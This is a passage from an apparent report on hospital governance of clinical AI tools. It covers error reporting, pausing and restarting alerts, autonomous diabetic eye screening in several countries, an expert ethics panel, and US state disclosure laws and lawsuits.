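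Staff can make the same mistake. They may not know that a tool on their ward uses AI, or may attribute its error to a colleague. The flag is least useful when a tool misses a case, because the nurse then has no reason to tick the box. Some health systems therefore have governance staff review any safety report that might involve AI. If a report describes late treatment, a reviewer could check what the deterioration or sepsis alert had calculated for that patient, even if the nurse did not mention the alert.

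Fear also keeps health workers from reporting errors. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the patient safety organisation ECRI listed a culture of blame among the things that discourage them from reporting concerns. A nurse who expects to be disciplined for overriding an alert has little reason to report doing so.

Davis, Embí and Matheny write in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (2024) that hospitals have long relied on users' complaints to find failing models. They think complaints should be the last resort, because by the time users complain, an error may have reached patients and staff may have stopped trusting the tool. They recommend three earlier safeguards. Developers can build models that depend less on patterns likely to change. A team can watch for planned changes, such as a new laboratory code, and adjust the affected models beforehand. Software can also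 monitor performance and prompt an update when it falls. Users will still notice some problems that the software misses, such as an accurate prediction that arrives too late to use because the ward's routine has changed.

A hospital can make reporting easier with a button next to the tool's output. Joyce and colleagues suggest a thumbs up or thumbs down for output that seems wrong or strange. Easy reporting matters most for language models, because staff can use them in ways that no committee has reviewed. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes a system in which clinicians wrote their own reusable tasks for a model that searches patients' records. Staff ran 752 of these tasks a total of 15,322 times, but only two had completed central review for use across the organisation. Restricting who could write tasks had led clinicians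 to keep them in personal documents, where nobody could monitor them. The paper recommends letting clinicians write tasks freely, logging everything, reviewing a task more thoroughly as more people use it, and letting users report errors immediately.

*From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity*, a 2026 paper on AI governance, warns that users' feedback may never reach the people with authority to change a tool. Duke's use of named owners is a good answer to this problem, provided the hospital names a new owner whenever one changes jobs.

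### Rules for stopping a tool

Joyce and colleagues advise all health systems to write rules for pausing a tool before it launches, but they do not describe Duke's own rules. They say the team introducing a tool should set limits for its performance, errors and safety events, and decide what happens if the tool crosses one. In *High Time for Pathology AI*, Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) similarly want laboratories to specify in advance how a tool should behave when it fails and when a person must step in.

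Choosing the limits is harder. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, lists which measurements should trigger action as an open research question. The obvious measurement for a deterioration alert is its positive predictive value (PPV), but calculating it may take weeks of outcomes, and good treatment can prevent the outcome that would have proved an alert right. Davis and colleagues add that a change can be statistically significant without mattering to patients. A large hospital could detect a fall in PPV from 20% to 19% and have no reason to stop the alert.

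Alert counts are available immediately, but their usefulness depends on the size of the hospital. Suppose an alert normally fires 24 times a day, at random but at a steady average rate. The chance of no alerts in a given six-hour period is about 1 in 400, so six hours without one is a good reason to check the software. At a small hospital with six alerts a day, the chance is 22%, so the same silence is very little evidence of a fault. That hospital needs a separate signal that the software is running and receiving fresh data.

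Somebody must also have the authority to act on a limit overnight, when no committee is meeting. If a supervisor pauses a working alert by mistake, staff lose its help and do some extra checks until morning, which is less serious than nurses relying on falsely reassuring scores because nobody paused a broken one. This is a reason to make alerts easy to pause and harder to restart, as long as the ward has another way to watch its patients.

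That other way is the substitute workflow, a written plan for doing the work without the tool. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) has the most detailed instructions for such a plan. The council is a coalition of private health organisations that advises the American government on threats to the sector. Its guide is voluntary and mainly about cybersecurity. It calls for a manual procedure for every AI system in an important clinical workflow. Staff should practise the procedure at least once a year and show that they can carry it out, partly because long reliance on AI can erode their skills.

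The council also asks hospitals to estimate what would happen if each tool were unavailable for one hour, 24 hours, 72 hours and a week. For example, doctors can manage without a summarising tool for an hour by reading the notes, but after a week the clinic may need longer appointments or more doctors. Several tools may also fail together because they depend on the same language model or cloud provider, so an AI tool's substitute should not be another that runs on the same system.

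Bedside staff, not just managers, need to be told as soon as someone pauses an alert, because staff cannot tell that it is paused just from not receiving it.

Before a hospital restarts a tool, the council wants it to find and fix the cause of the failure. The hospital should then test the tool against its original performance. It should also test the tool on data like those from the period of the failure, because a tool can pass on its old test records and still fail on the data that caused the problem. Clinicians should check whether any patients treated during that period need follow-up.

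### A hypothetical overnight pause

In the following hypothetical case, the AI reviewers and owners have the same roles as at Duke, and most of the steps follow the council's guide, but the hospital, its rules and all the numbers are invented.

A hospital with 240 inpatients uses software that warns when a patient is deteriorating. At 10 p.m., an update to the record system stops new vital signs from reaching the software, which keeps calculating scores from old ones. At 1 a.m., a nurse finds a patient with fast breathing and low blood pressure whom the software rates as low risk. She calls the rapid response team, which treats the patient. Then she phones the night nursing supervisor and files a report with an AI flag.

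The hospital's rules let the supervisor pause the alert if its data are more than two hours old on more than one ward. In the first hour, the technician on call finds data that old on three wards, and the supervisor pauses the alert at 1.20 a.m. A notice appears on every record screen, and the supervisor phones the nurse in charge of each ward. The technician saves the logs and the software version before changing anything, to preserve the evidence.

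Nurses switch to a paper score they practised in the last drill. They measure each patient's vital signs and add up points for abnormal ones, starting with the patients measured longest ago. At three minutes a patient, one round takes 12 hours of nursing time, or 15 minutes for each of the 48 nurses on duty.

On the first day, the supervisor tells the day staff about the pause when they arrive. The AI clinical reviewer and the central monitor join the safety review and inform the governance leaders. The model owner contacts the vendor and checks whether any other tool gets vital signs through the same connection. The clinical owner has to find staff for rounds every four hours, which take 72 hours of nursing time a day.

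The model owner also recalculates the scores for the 3 hours and 20 minutes before the pause, using the correct vital signs. Nine patients should have triggered an alert. Staff had already noticed seven of them, and the paper round found the other two. Doctors review the care of all nine, and if the delay harmed anyone, a senior clinician tells the patient or family.

The technician repairs the connection on the second day, but the alert stays off. The model owner tests it on the original validation records and on data from the night of the failure, then runs it silently for three days while nurses continue the paper rounds. On the sixth day, the clinical owner approves the restart and the supervisor tells every ward. The governance committee asks why a nurse found the fault before any monitor detected it, and adds an automatic warning for vital signs that are more than an hour old.

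Staffing is the weakest part of this plan. A hospital that cannot spare 72 hours of nursing time a day will be tempted to skip the silent test and restart the tool early. It could save time by checking stable patients less often, but it should decide this before launch, when staff are less likely to be tired or rushed.

### Tools that hospitals retired

Health systems retire some AI tools permanently. In *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*, from Becker's Hospital Review, executives described what they had dropped, replaced or decided to keep.

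| Organisation | Tool | What happened | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baptist Health South Florida | Virtual care navigator for patients | Dropped | Poor advice and little use |
| City of Hope, California | Commercial tool for improving clinical documentation | Replaced with its own | Data security and privacy |
| FMOL Health, Louisiana | Billing tool | Cancelled before launch | Harder to set up than promised |
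| Mahaska Health, Iowa | Separate AI pilots | Abandoned | Unproven, or likely to duplicate Epic's tools |
| John Muir Health, California | Several pilots with disappointing results | Kept | Vendors were still improving them |

Baptist's navigator was supposed to direct patients to the right kind of care. In nine out of ten cases, it recommended urgent or emergency care when the patient had a better option. Fewer than 100 patients used it each month, so it probably gave this advice to fewer than 90 a month. The article does not report how Baptist judged which options were better or whether patients followed the advice.

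A navigator that sends nearly everyone to emergency care will rarely miss a serious illness, so it could have excellent sensitivity and still be useless. Patients sent there unnecessarily face long waits and large bills, and they delay care for others. A hospital that set limits only for missed emergencies would not have stopped this tool. Baptist at least had an easy fallback, since patients could choose a clinic or phone for advice as they had before.

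It is the only tool in the article that a health system withdrew because it gave patients poor advice. UC Davis also stopped using the BioButton, after finding no clear advantage over its existing monitors. There are surely more such withdrawals that went unreported, since hospitals have little reason to publicise their failures. John Muir's decision to keep its weak pilots is reasonable for software that handles paperwork. But if a tool influences care, the vendor needs a deadline for improving it, or the hospital could keep a bad tool indefinitely.

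Evidence about outages is even scarcer. Neither the council's guide, which covers how to prepare for them, nor the accounts of Michigan's sepsis shutdown include data on how patients fared during real outages. Hospitals could begin to fill this gap by recording every outage and comparing how quickly staff treated deteriorating patients with and without the alert. Because one hospital would have too few cases to learn much, hospitals could pool their records.

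### National guidance and shared reports

Duke's procedure closely matches what national bodies now recommend. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) issued joint guidance on 17 September 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* lists the guidance's seven elements: governance, patient privacy, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training.

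Hospitals should name the people responsible for monitoring AI tools, test the tools regularly and arrange for vendors to tell them about changes in performance, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in JAMA, summarises recommendations that hospitals include AI incidents in their existing safety systems, as Duke does with its flag, and send confidential reports, without patients' identities, to independent organisations.

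The Joint Commission and CHAI call the guidance an "initial, high-level document", and it leaves most of the details to hospitals. The National Law Review notes that it is not binding. According to 24x7, in 2026 the Joint Commission introduced a voluntary certification in responsible AI use, and CHAI published more detailed governance playbooks. Certification may encourage good practice, but the first hospitals to apply will probably be those that already monitor their tools.

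ECRI, an independent non-profit that investigates safety problems in health care, expanded its Problem Reporting Network in August 2026 to cover errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI. It investigates the reports and tells the people who sent them what it found. The network has operated since 1972, and reporting is free and confidential, according to AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care*.

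Sharing reports can reveal a pattern that no single hospital would notice. If a vendor's tool makes the same strange error once a year at each of 50 hospitals, each hospital will probably treat it as a one-off, but a national network could receive about one report a week. This works only if hospitals send their reports and describe the tool and its version precisely enough for ECRI to match them.

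ECRI also surveyed 124 leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Nearly a third had seen AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9%, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These figures probably greatly understate how many organisations had errors. At Mount Sinai, a detector flagged nearly one in eight claims in AI-written summaries, so almost any hospital that uses such a tool should have had wrong output within days. The survey is better evidence of how few errors safety leaders hear about.

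A registry avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing an error. Joyce and colleagues describe one run by the American College of Radiology, which automatically collects results from certain AI tools at participating organisations and sends each organisation an analysis of its own results. A registry also includes cases in which the tool was right, so it can provide error rates, which voluntary reports cannot. Registries are easier to build for radiology tools than for summarising tools because a later scan or biopsy often shows whether the radiology software was correct.

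### Oversight after launch

Published accounts of AI in hospitals rarely describe a procedure like Duke's. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch.

Yesil concludes that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live". This goes further than the finding supports, because a study can omit existing monitoring, especially if the researchers stopped collecting data soon after launch. In the 2024 national survey, 79% of American hospitals with predictive AI said they monitored at least some of their models. But monitoring by a data scientist differs from oversight by clinicians, who can recognise when an accurate score is no longer useful.

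*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) calls working examples of governance rare but describes one, a system that combines controlled experiments, live feedback from clinicians, technical monitoring and cost tracking for a single AI agent. The system shows that continuous oversight is feasible. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* reports that staff at a British National Health Service trust found safety and monitoring gaps while introducing fracture-detection software, and turned them into a checklist for later projects. They have used the checklist on other tools in the trust but do not count this as independent validation.

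Vendors' monitoring also has gaps. Australia's medical regulator spent a year reviewing AI scribes and found that some had inadequate monitoring or had expanded beyond their original purpose. In August 2026 it said it would begin compliance action against some suppliers, according to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026). A hospital that relies on its vendor to detect errors should therefore ask what the vendor measures.

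### Whether these procedures reduce harm

No study seems to show that AI flags, stopping rules or written substitutes reduce harm to patients. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues found that studies of clinical AI after development were too varied to combine into one estimate of effect. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, also a 2026 review, found verified measurements of workflow or process in only 4.7% of the records it covered. Researchers usually measure a model's accuracy, and much less often measure what staff do with its output.

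The tools themselves often lack evidence about patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and publications for every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only three had studies of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission. The procedures for reporting and pausing such tools are unlikely to have better evidence.

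Part of the difficulty is that the number of reports, the most convenient measure, is misleading. A good reporting system should increase that number, so a hospital that introduces an AI flag may appear to become more dangerous. Better measures would be the time from the start of a fault to the pause and the number of patients affected during that time. In the hypothetical case, the delay was 3 hours and 20 minutes, and nine patients missed an alert.

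A hospital could test these procedures without waiting for an accident. It could run a hidden copy of the alert, feed it old vital signs, and time how long the monitoring team takes to notice. It could also introduce the flag on half its wards first and compare how many known errors staff report in each half. These tests would show whether the procedures work at that hospital, though they would not prove that the procedures save lives.

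The lack of evidence is a weak reason to delay the cheaper steps. A box on an existing form, a name beside each tool and a phone number for the night supervisor cost little and seem unlikely to harm patients. Regular drills and spare nursing capacity are much more expensive, so hospitals should probably reserve them for tools whose failure could injure someone within hours, such as a deterioration alert on a ward where staff no longer do their own rounds.

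## Eye screening by AI without a specialist's review

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults. It may cause no symptoms at first, so patients need regular eye examinations to find it while treatment can still protect their sight. Many never have an examination, partly because it usually requires a separate appointment with an eye specialist.

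Autonomous AI lets an ordinary clinic examine a patient's eyes during a diabetes visit. With no specialist involved, usually nobody in the room can override the result, so safety depends on what the clinic does after each result. A nurse may notice that a sepsis alert does not fit the patient, but a camera operator with no training in eye disease cannot tell whether the software has missed a leaking blood vessel.

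### From photograph to result

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous AI tool for eye screening. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, describe how it works. An operator takes two photographs of each eye, and the software prompts the operator to take another if the quality is too poor. Within a minute of the last photograph, it reports either that disease is present and the patient needs a specialist, or that disease is absent and the patient should return in 12 months. If three attempts fail, it reports that the image quality is insufficient.

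In the trial that led to its authorisation, the tool had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%. Suppose a clinic gets readable photographs from 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have disease that needs a specialist. The tool flags 87 of those 100, along with 81 of the other 900. A specialist can correct the 81 false alarms if those patients keep their appointments. But the clinic tells the 13 patients with missed disease to come back in a year, and nobody looks at their photographs in the meantime.

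A negative result also applies to only one disease. *Screening for diabetic retinopathy at a health centre in South Africa* followed patients whom an optometrist had referred to an ophthalmologist. Of the 25 whose outcomes were known, seven had retinopathy and 18 had cataracts or glaucoma. A tool that checks only for retinopathy could have falsely reassured some of those 18.

### Google's tool in Thai clinics

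Thailand's health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, but the country had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, a process that could take up to 10 weeks. Google's software could in principle give a result in under 10 minutes.

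*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes observations of and interviews with nurses at 11 clinics that used Google's eye-screening software. The software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a quality threshold, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only 10 patients in two hours.

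Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean travel and missed work. Nurses thought some of these trips were unnecessary, and they lost time retaking or editing the photographs. The patients had agreed to be observed and medically supervised as part of a study.

Refusing to interpret a blurred image is safer than guessing, but in Thailand it meant that patients had to travel to see a specialist. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that Google then changed the study's rules so that an eye specialist reviewed each unreadable image alongside the patient's records before deciding on a referral. This was a better fallback because patients didn't have to travel for that review.

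*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports on a larger Thai study of 7,651 patients, in which specialists also checked every image as a safety measure. Of these patients, 31.5% needed a referral for eye disease, unreadable images or poor vision.

### The trial in young Americans

Wolf and colleagues tested whether autonomous AI would get more young people with diabetes examined. They recruited 164 patients aged 8 to 21 at two sites in Baltimore and assigned them at random. One group of 81 had the AI examination during their visit. The other 83 got a referral to an optometrist or ophthalmologist, an explanation of why the examination mattered and a handout on how to arrange it.

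All 81 patients in the AI group completed an examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group within six months. The researchers excluded one patient who had joined another eye study. Staff examined the AI group at the visit where they enrolled, which makes the 100% less surprising. The 22% is more informative, because most patients in the referral group did not get an examination even though they had just heard why they needed one.

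Of the 25 patients the AI flagged, 16 (64%) saw an eye care provider within six months and nine did not. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the referral group. The comparison is uneven because the flagged patients had just learned that they might have eye disease, while the referral group had no result to worry about.

A retina specialist who reviewed the AI group's images found no missed cases and put the specificity at 78.9%. These figures imply that about 10 of the 25 flagged patients had disease and 15 did not. Missing follow-up poses the greatest risk to the sight of patients with disease, but the trial report does not state how many of the nine who missed it were among those 10.

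A study coordinator obtained written informed consent before assigning anyone to a group, and only six of the 170 eligible patients declined. An IRB approved the trial, and an independent board monitored its safety. The specialist checked every image because the tool was not authorised for patients under 22. These patients therefore consented to a safer arrangement than a clinic relying on the AI alone would provide.

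### Unreadable photographs in everyday use

None of the 81 young patients had an unreadable result, although staff did not use drops to widen their pupils. Older patients are harder to photograph. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, 2026) tested the same tool on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. Staff there did not use drops or retake images that the software had rejected. Brant, Singh and colleagues (*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, 2025) checked a sample of images from Google's tool, which had screened more than 600,000 people in India. MDedge reported earlier figures from American clinics, and AEYE Health's *AEYE-DS Clinical Trials Published* (2026) gives the manufacturer's own figure for a newer tool.

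| Setting | Conditions | No usable image |
|---|---|---|
| American primary care | Medical assistants took the photographs | 42.5% of photographs |
| American specialty clinics | Trained photographers | 14.5% of photographs |
| German diabetes hospital | No drops or retakes after rejection | 36.6% of patients |
| Indian clinics and hospitals | Drops if the first photographs failed | 20.9% of sampled images |
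| AEYE-DS trials | Manufacturer's trials | About 1% of patients |

The rates are not strictly comparable, because some are based on patients and others on photographs. But they show why a clinic should measure its own rate before promising patients an immediate result.

Unreadable results are also more common among people who need care. In the German study, staff could not get a full set of images for 10.5% of all patients and 37% of those with severe retinopathy in the left eye. Cataracts and small pupils also caused failures. In India, the tool rejected 32.5% of images from patients over 60 and 14.9% from younger patients. A clinic that files an unreadable result as "not tested" and doesn't follow up would neglect many of the patients at greatest risk.

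Accuracy figures often leave out patients without readable images. Hunfeld and colleagues found a sensitivity of 94.4% for severe disease among patients with readable images, but a lower sensitivity when they included all patients.

A tool can also accept too many images. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) tested a different tool at a health centre in Punjab, and it accepted 99.5% of eyes. Human graders considered 50 of the 686 eyes unreadable, but the tool accepted almost all of those. A low rejection rate may therefore mean that a tool is grading images too poor to give a reliable result.

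Some failures are easy to prevent. A medical student in the German study had 47% of patients' images rejected on the first day and none on the fourth, although the rate rose to 19% after a break of more than six months. The Punjab team set up a dark room where patients sat for at least two minutes to let their pupils widen. Eye drops widen pupils more reliably. They can, rarely, trigger acute glaucoma, which happened to two of 6,760 people in a study cited by Hunfeld and colleagues.

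### Checking the tool after launch

Of these programmes, the one run by Google and Aravind Eye Hospitals had the most thorough monitoring. About once a quarter, they drew roughly 400 images at random from all uses of the tool, and three American ophthalmologists graded each one. The published analysis covered 4,537 images from 45 Aravind sites.

The tool's sensitivity for severe retinopathy was 97.0%. It rated the few cases it missed as moderate, which still led to a referral, so it referred every patient with severe disease and readable images. There were only 146 such patients, so the true rate of missed referrals could still be about 2%. In a broader group that included patients with swelling at the centre of the retina, the tool failed to refer 3.7%.

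The results may slightly overstate the tool's performance because Brant and colleagues left out images on which the three graders could not agree, and these were probably the hardest. Many patients also had more protection than the tool alone provided, because an ophthalmologist remotely reviewed cases from the rural vision centres and examined patients in person at the hospitals. Only the diabetes clinics relied on the photograph and the software alone.

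The sample also supports Google's decision in Thailand to have people review rejected images. The software rejected 947 images, but the ophthalmologists found only 596 unreadable, so they could read at least 351 (37%) of the rejected images. Remote review could have spared many of the patients concerned a journey.

### Whether patients reach a specialist

Giving patients a result immediately seems to make them more likely to see a specialist. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Rwandan trial of patients who all needed a referral. Of those who got the AI's result immediately, 51.5% attended, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader. *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care*, published by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine in October 2026, reports a larger effect from a trial in Tanzania,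 where patients who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend follow-up.

A pooled analysis of six studies found a similar ratio of 1.89, with a wide 95% confidence interval (1.18 to 3.03). *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* attributes the improvement both to the software and to how clinics reorganised referrals and encouraged patients. This seems right, since a fast result helps only if the clinic uses the time saved to explain it and arrange the next appointment.

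Primary care clinics at Johns Hopkins referred adults after a positive or unreadable AI screening result. In a study of 3,745 people, *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026) linked the programme to more at-risk patients reaching eye care. The study was not randomised, so other differences between patients could explain part of the result.

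The Punjab programme did much worse. It referred 64 patients and reached 28 by telephone a month later. Only nine had followed the advice, and Duggal and colleagues report that five patients went to facilities with no eye care. The most common reason for not going was the harvest. Giving patients an appointment at a named hospital after the harvest might have helped, but better software would not have.

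### What 14 experts recommended

In *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, Nichol, Youssef and colleagues (2026) asked 14 experts how research ethics should apply to trials of these tools, using the American research on young people as the example. They ran a Delphi study, in which a panel answers several rounds of questions and discusses the results to find where its members agree. The panel worked from seven principles endorsed by the National Institutes of Health: social and clinical value, scientific validity, fair selection of participants, a favourable balance of risks and benefits, independent review, informed consent, and respect for participants.

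The study made nine recommendations. When seeking consent, researchers should explain what part the AI plays in decisions about care and whether anyone may use patients' data beyond the trial. They should test the tool in the kinds of clinics where it will be used and check whether its performance changes between them. Besides measuring accuracy, they should find out whether patients can get appropriate care after the AI recommends it.

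Another recommendation is that researchers decide in advance how large a performance difference between patient groups would require them to modify the tool, monitor it or keep it out of use. This prevents them from finding a large difference and then deciding it is acceptable, and it would have made several earlier deployments safer.

The panel split almost evenly on four statements. One was that evaluating clinical AI is not significantly different from evaluating any other treatment or test. Two others were that it is different, one because results may not transfer to other places and the other because they depend more on things like access to care afterwards. The last would have required separate cost-effectiveness figures for different populations.

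The disagreement about whether AI is special probably matters little in practice. At least 80% of those who rated the statements agreed that it is hard to know whether a tool will work in other places, and both sides could support testing it in those places.

In the written answers, one panellist questioned whether researchers could "just sit back and watch" how many children with positive results saw an ophthalmologist, or had a duty to book appointments for those who did not go. If researchers step in, they no longer learn what would happen in ordinary care, but they could record who had attended by a fixed date and then help everyone else. Six months, the period in the youth trial, seems too long to leave a child with serious disease.

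### How much weight the panel can bear

A panel of fourteen people can identify problems, but their agreement does not show that a recommendation works. Ten rated the statements in the second survey, and two others sent written comments after the deadline. Eight votes were enough for "strong agreement", so a statement with exactly eight would lose that rating if one person changed their mind. All the panellists were based in the United States, and only two represented patients. A panel from Thailand or rural India might have given more attention to transport and the number of specialists.

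Nichol and colleagues chose the panel candidates from published medical research, which favours academics over nurses who operate the cameras. Nichol's co-authors included Risa Wolf, who led the youth trial, and Michael Abramoff, who developed its AI tool. The team told the panel that earlier work in children had demonstrated "safety, effectiveness, and equity". Panellists who accepted this may have worried less about the tool's accuracy and more about what happened after the result.

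The recommendations may be right, but the panel did not test any of them. The one on follow-up care has good support from Punjab, where most referred patients were not known to have reached a specialist. A hospital should treat the recommendations as questions to answer with its own patients.

### Consent when no specialist is present

The youth trial, the German study and the Indian study all obtained written consent, but they were research and do not show what clinics tell patients when such a tool is in routine use. Asking permission is practical because the patient has to sit in front of a camera anyway.

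The explanation to patients could be short. Staff should tell the patient that no eye specialist will check the photographs before the result is given, that the tool looks for only one disease and can miss it, and that an unreadable photograph means another appointment. Staff should also say where that appointment would be and what it might cost, because the extra appointment was the main burden on patients in Thailand.

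Staff should also explain that a patient who refuses AI screening may get no eye examination. In Baltimore, only 22% of the young people referred to a specialist saw one within six months. The clinic should therefore book the specialist appointment before the patient leaves.

### The fallback, and where specialists are scarce

Because nobody can override the result on the spot, the clinic has to plan the fallback before it screens anyone. The software should reject poor images, and staff should refer every patient whose result is positive or uncertain. The clinic should book the referral appointment and contact anyone who does not attend. A specialist should also re-examine a random sample of negative results, because those patients have no other reason to come back before the next annual test.

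The sample of negative results checked has to be large. Suppose 1 in 200 negative results is wrong and a specialist checks 400 each quarter. The specialist would expect to find two errors, or four if the error rate doubled. But even if the rate stayed the same, there would be about a 14% chance of finding four or more. Small clinics would need to pool their results to detect anything less than a very large rise in the error rate.

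The strongest objection is that a referral is not a fallback if nobody is available to see the patient. If Thailand met its 60% target and referred 31.5% of those screened, as in the larger study, it would make about 850,000 referrals a year, or more than 4,000 for each of its 200 retinal specialists. General ophthalmologists could see some of these patients, but the specialists already have other patients to treat.

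AI can reduce this load as well as add to it. Specialists who no longer read every photograph have more time for treatment, and remote review can prevent some unnecessary referrals. A second AI tool may prevent others. In a June 2026 trial, researchers used AI to read a more detailed retinal scan before referring patients with suspected swelling at the centre of the retina. HealthDay's *AI OCT Based System Noninferior for Diabetic Macular Edema Detection* (2026) reports that this reduced unnecessary referrals without doing worse than standard practice. But many screening clinics do not have the scanner.

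Some of the Delphi panellists thought that a patient who knows about the disease and has to wait is better off than one who never finds out. Others worried about spending money on diagnoses that did not lead to treatment. The first view is reasonable if the clinic sends the most urgent cases first and the wait is short enough for treatment to help. It is much weaker for a patient who loses a day's wages because of a blurred photograph.

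A clinic can check before launch whether there will be enough appointments for the patients it refers. If it plans to screen 500 patients a month and expects to refer 30%, it needs 150 appointments a month. If the nearest eye hospital can offer only 60, the clinic should start with about 200 patients a month, giving priority to those at highest risk, or arrange for someone to review the doubtful photographs remotely.

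## Laws and lawsuits on notice, human review and blame

Stanford's ethics reviews, Duke's AI flag and the accreditors' guidance are voluntary for other hospitals. Legislators have required a few safeguards, mainly notification and human review. None of the laws described here requires a hospital to plan how staff would work if a tool failed.

### AI-written messages in California

Under the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), a hospital, clinic or doctor's office that uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health must tell them that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. A letter or email must carry the disclaimer at the top, a chat must display it throughout, and a phone call must include it at the start and the end. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

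California also exempts any message that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed. A hospital can therefore either tell the patient about the AI or have a clinician check the text. This gives hospitals a reason to check messages, which probably prevents more harm than a disclaimer does. But the law does not define a review or require a record of one, so a doctor who skims a draft for five seconds has arguably complied. Even careful doctors miss errors, as they did with the wrongly expanded abbreviations in children's discharge documents. The ethical case for telling patients that software drafted a message is just as strong after a clinician has reviewed it, but the law does not require hospitals to tell them.

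The law does not cover most of the older tools. According to LexBlog, it applies to new content that a system creates, not to predictions or recommendations about existing data. It therefore excludes sepsis scores.

State licensing authorities enforce the law against hospitals and clinics, and the medical boards enforce it against doctors. The law doesn't give patients a right to refuse AI-written messages.

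### Two disclosure laws in Texas

Texas passed two overlapping laws in 2025. One of them, *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since 1 September 2025, lets health care practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment based on a patient's record. They must stay within the scope of their licence, review all records created with AI to the standards of the Texas Medical Board, and tell patients that they use AI. The law has no exception for emergencies. It doesn't specify when or how to tell patients, so a line in the registration papers might be enough.

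State agencies must investigate credible allegations, and after three violations they can suspend or revoke a licence. The attorney general can also sue for penalties of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation, $25,000 for a deliberate one, and $250,000 for deliberately using patients' health information for financial gain. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* describes the penalties as ranging from $5,000 to $250,000 per violation, but both figures are maximums.

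The second law, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, has applied since January 2026. If a provider uses an AI system "in relation to health care service or treatment", the patient must get a notice by the day treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The notice must be clear and in plain language, but it can be a link to a web page.

Lawyers and doctors' groups disagree about which tools the notice requirement covers. The notice has to tell people that they are "interacting with" an AI system, and the Texas Medical Association says the duty applies when a patient does so. That would include a chatbot but probably not a sepsis alert, which the patient never sees. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, in *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*, thinks the law could affect virtually any AI system used in connection with care. This broader reading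 fits the words "in relation to" better, but it would make the notice odd, since a patient whose blood pressure feeds a risk score is not interacting with the system. A cautious hospital would give the notice for both kinds of tool, and the extra burden is small because SB 1188 already requires disclosure of AI used for diagnosis.

Only the attorney general, not patients, can sue under the second law. The attorney general must first send the provider a written notice and wait 60 days, and cannot sue if the provider fixes the violation and documents the change in that time. After that, penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the provider could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it could not. It is unclear which penalty applies to failing to notify patients, because a hospital can start notifying new patients but can no longer notify past patients before their treatment.

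During an investigation, the attorney general can ask for a tool's known limitations, the measures used to evaluate it, and a description of how the hospital monitors it. This may encourage hospitals to keep such records, although the law does not require them to monitor anything.

### The Sharp HealthCare recording lawsuit

Older laws on recording conversations give patients more power. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it, and people recorded without their consent can sue for $5,000 per violation. In November 2025, a patient filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, over an AI scribe that records visits.

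The patient alleged that Sharp recorded his visit without his permission, and that his medical notes falsely stated that he had been told about the recording and had consented. If this is true, anyone checking the hospital's compliance from its records would have found nothing wrong.

The newer AI law, AB 3030, would have helped little in this case because it covers messages to patients, and a visit note is mainly for clinicians. Even if the law had applied, the note would probably have been exempt once the doctor had reviewed it. A hospital can reduce this risk cheaply by having the clinician ask for consent aloud at the start of the recording, so that the recording includes the patient's answer, and by keeping consent statements out of the note's template.

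### Federal rules on decision tools

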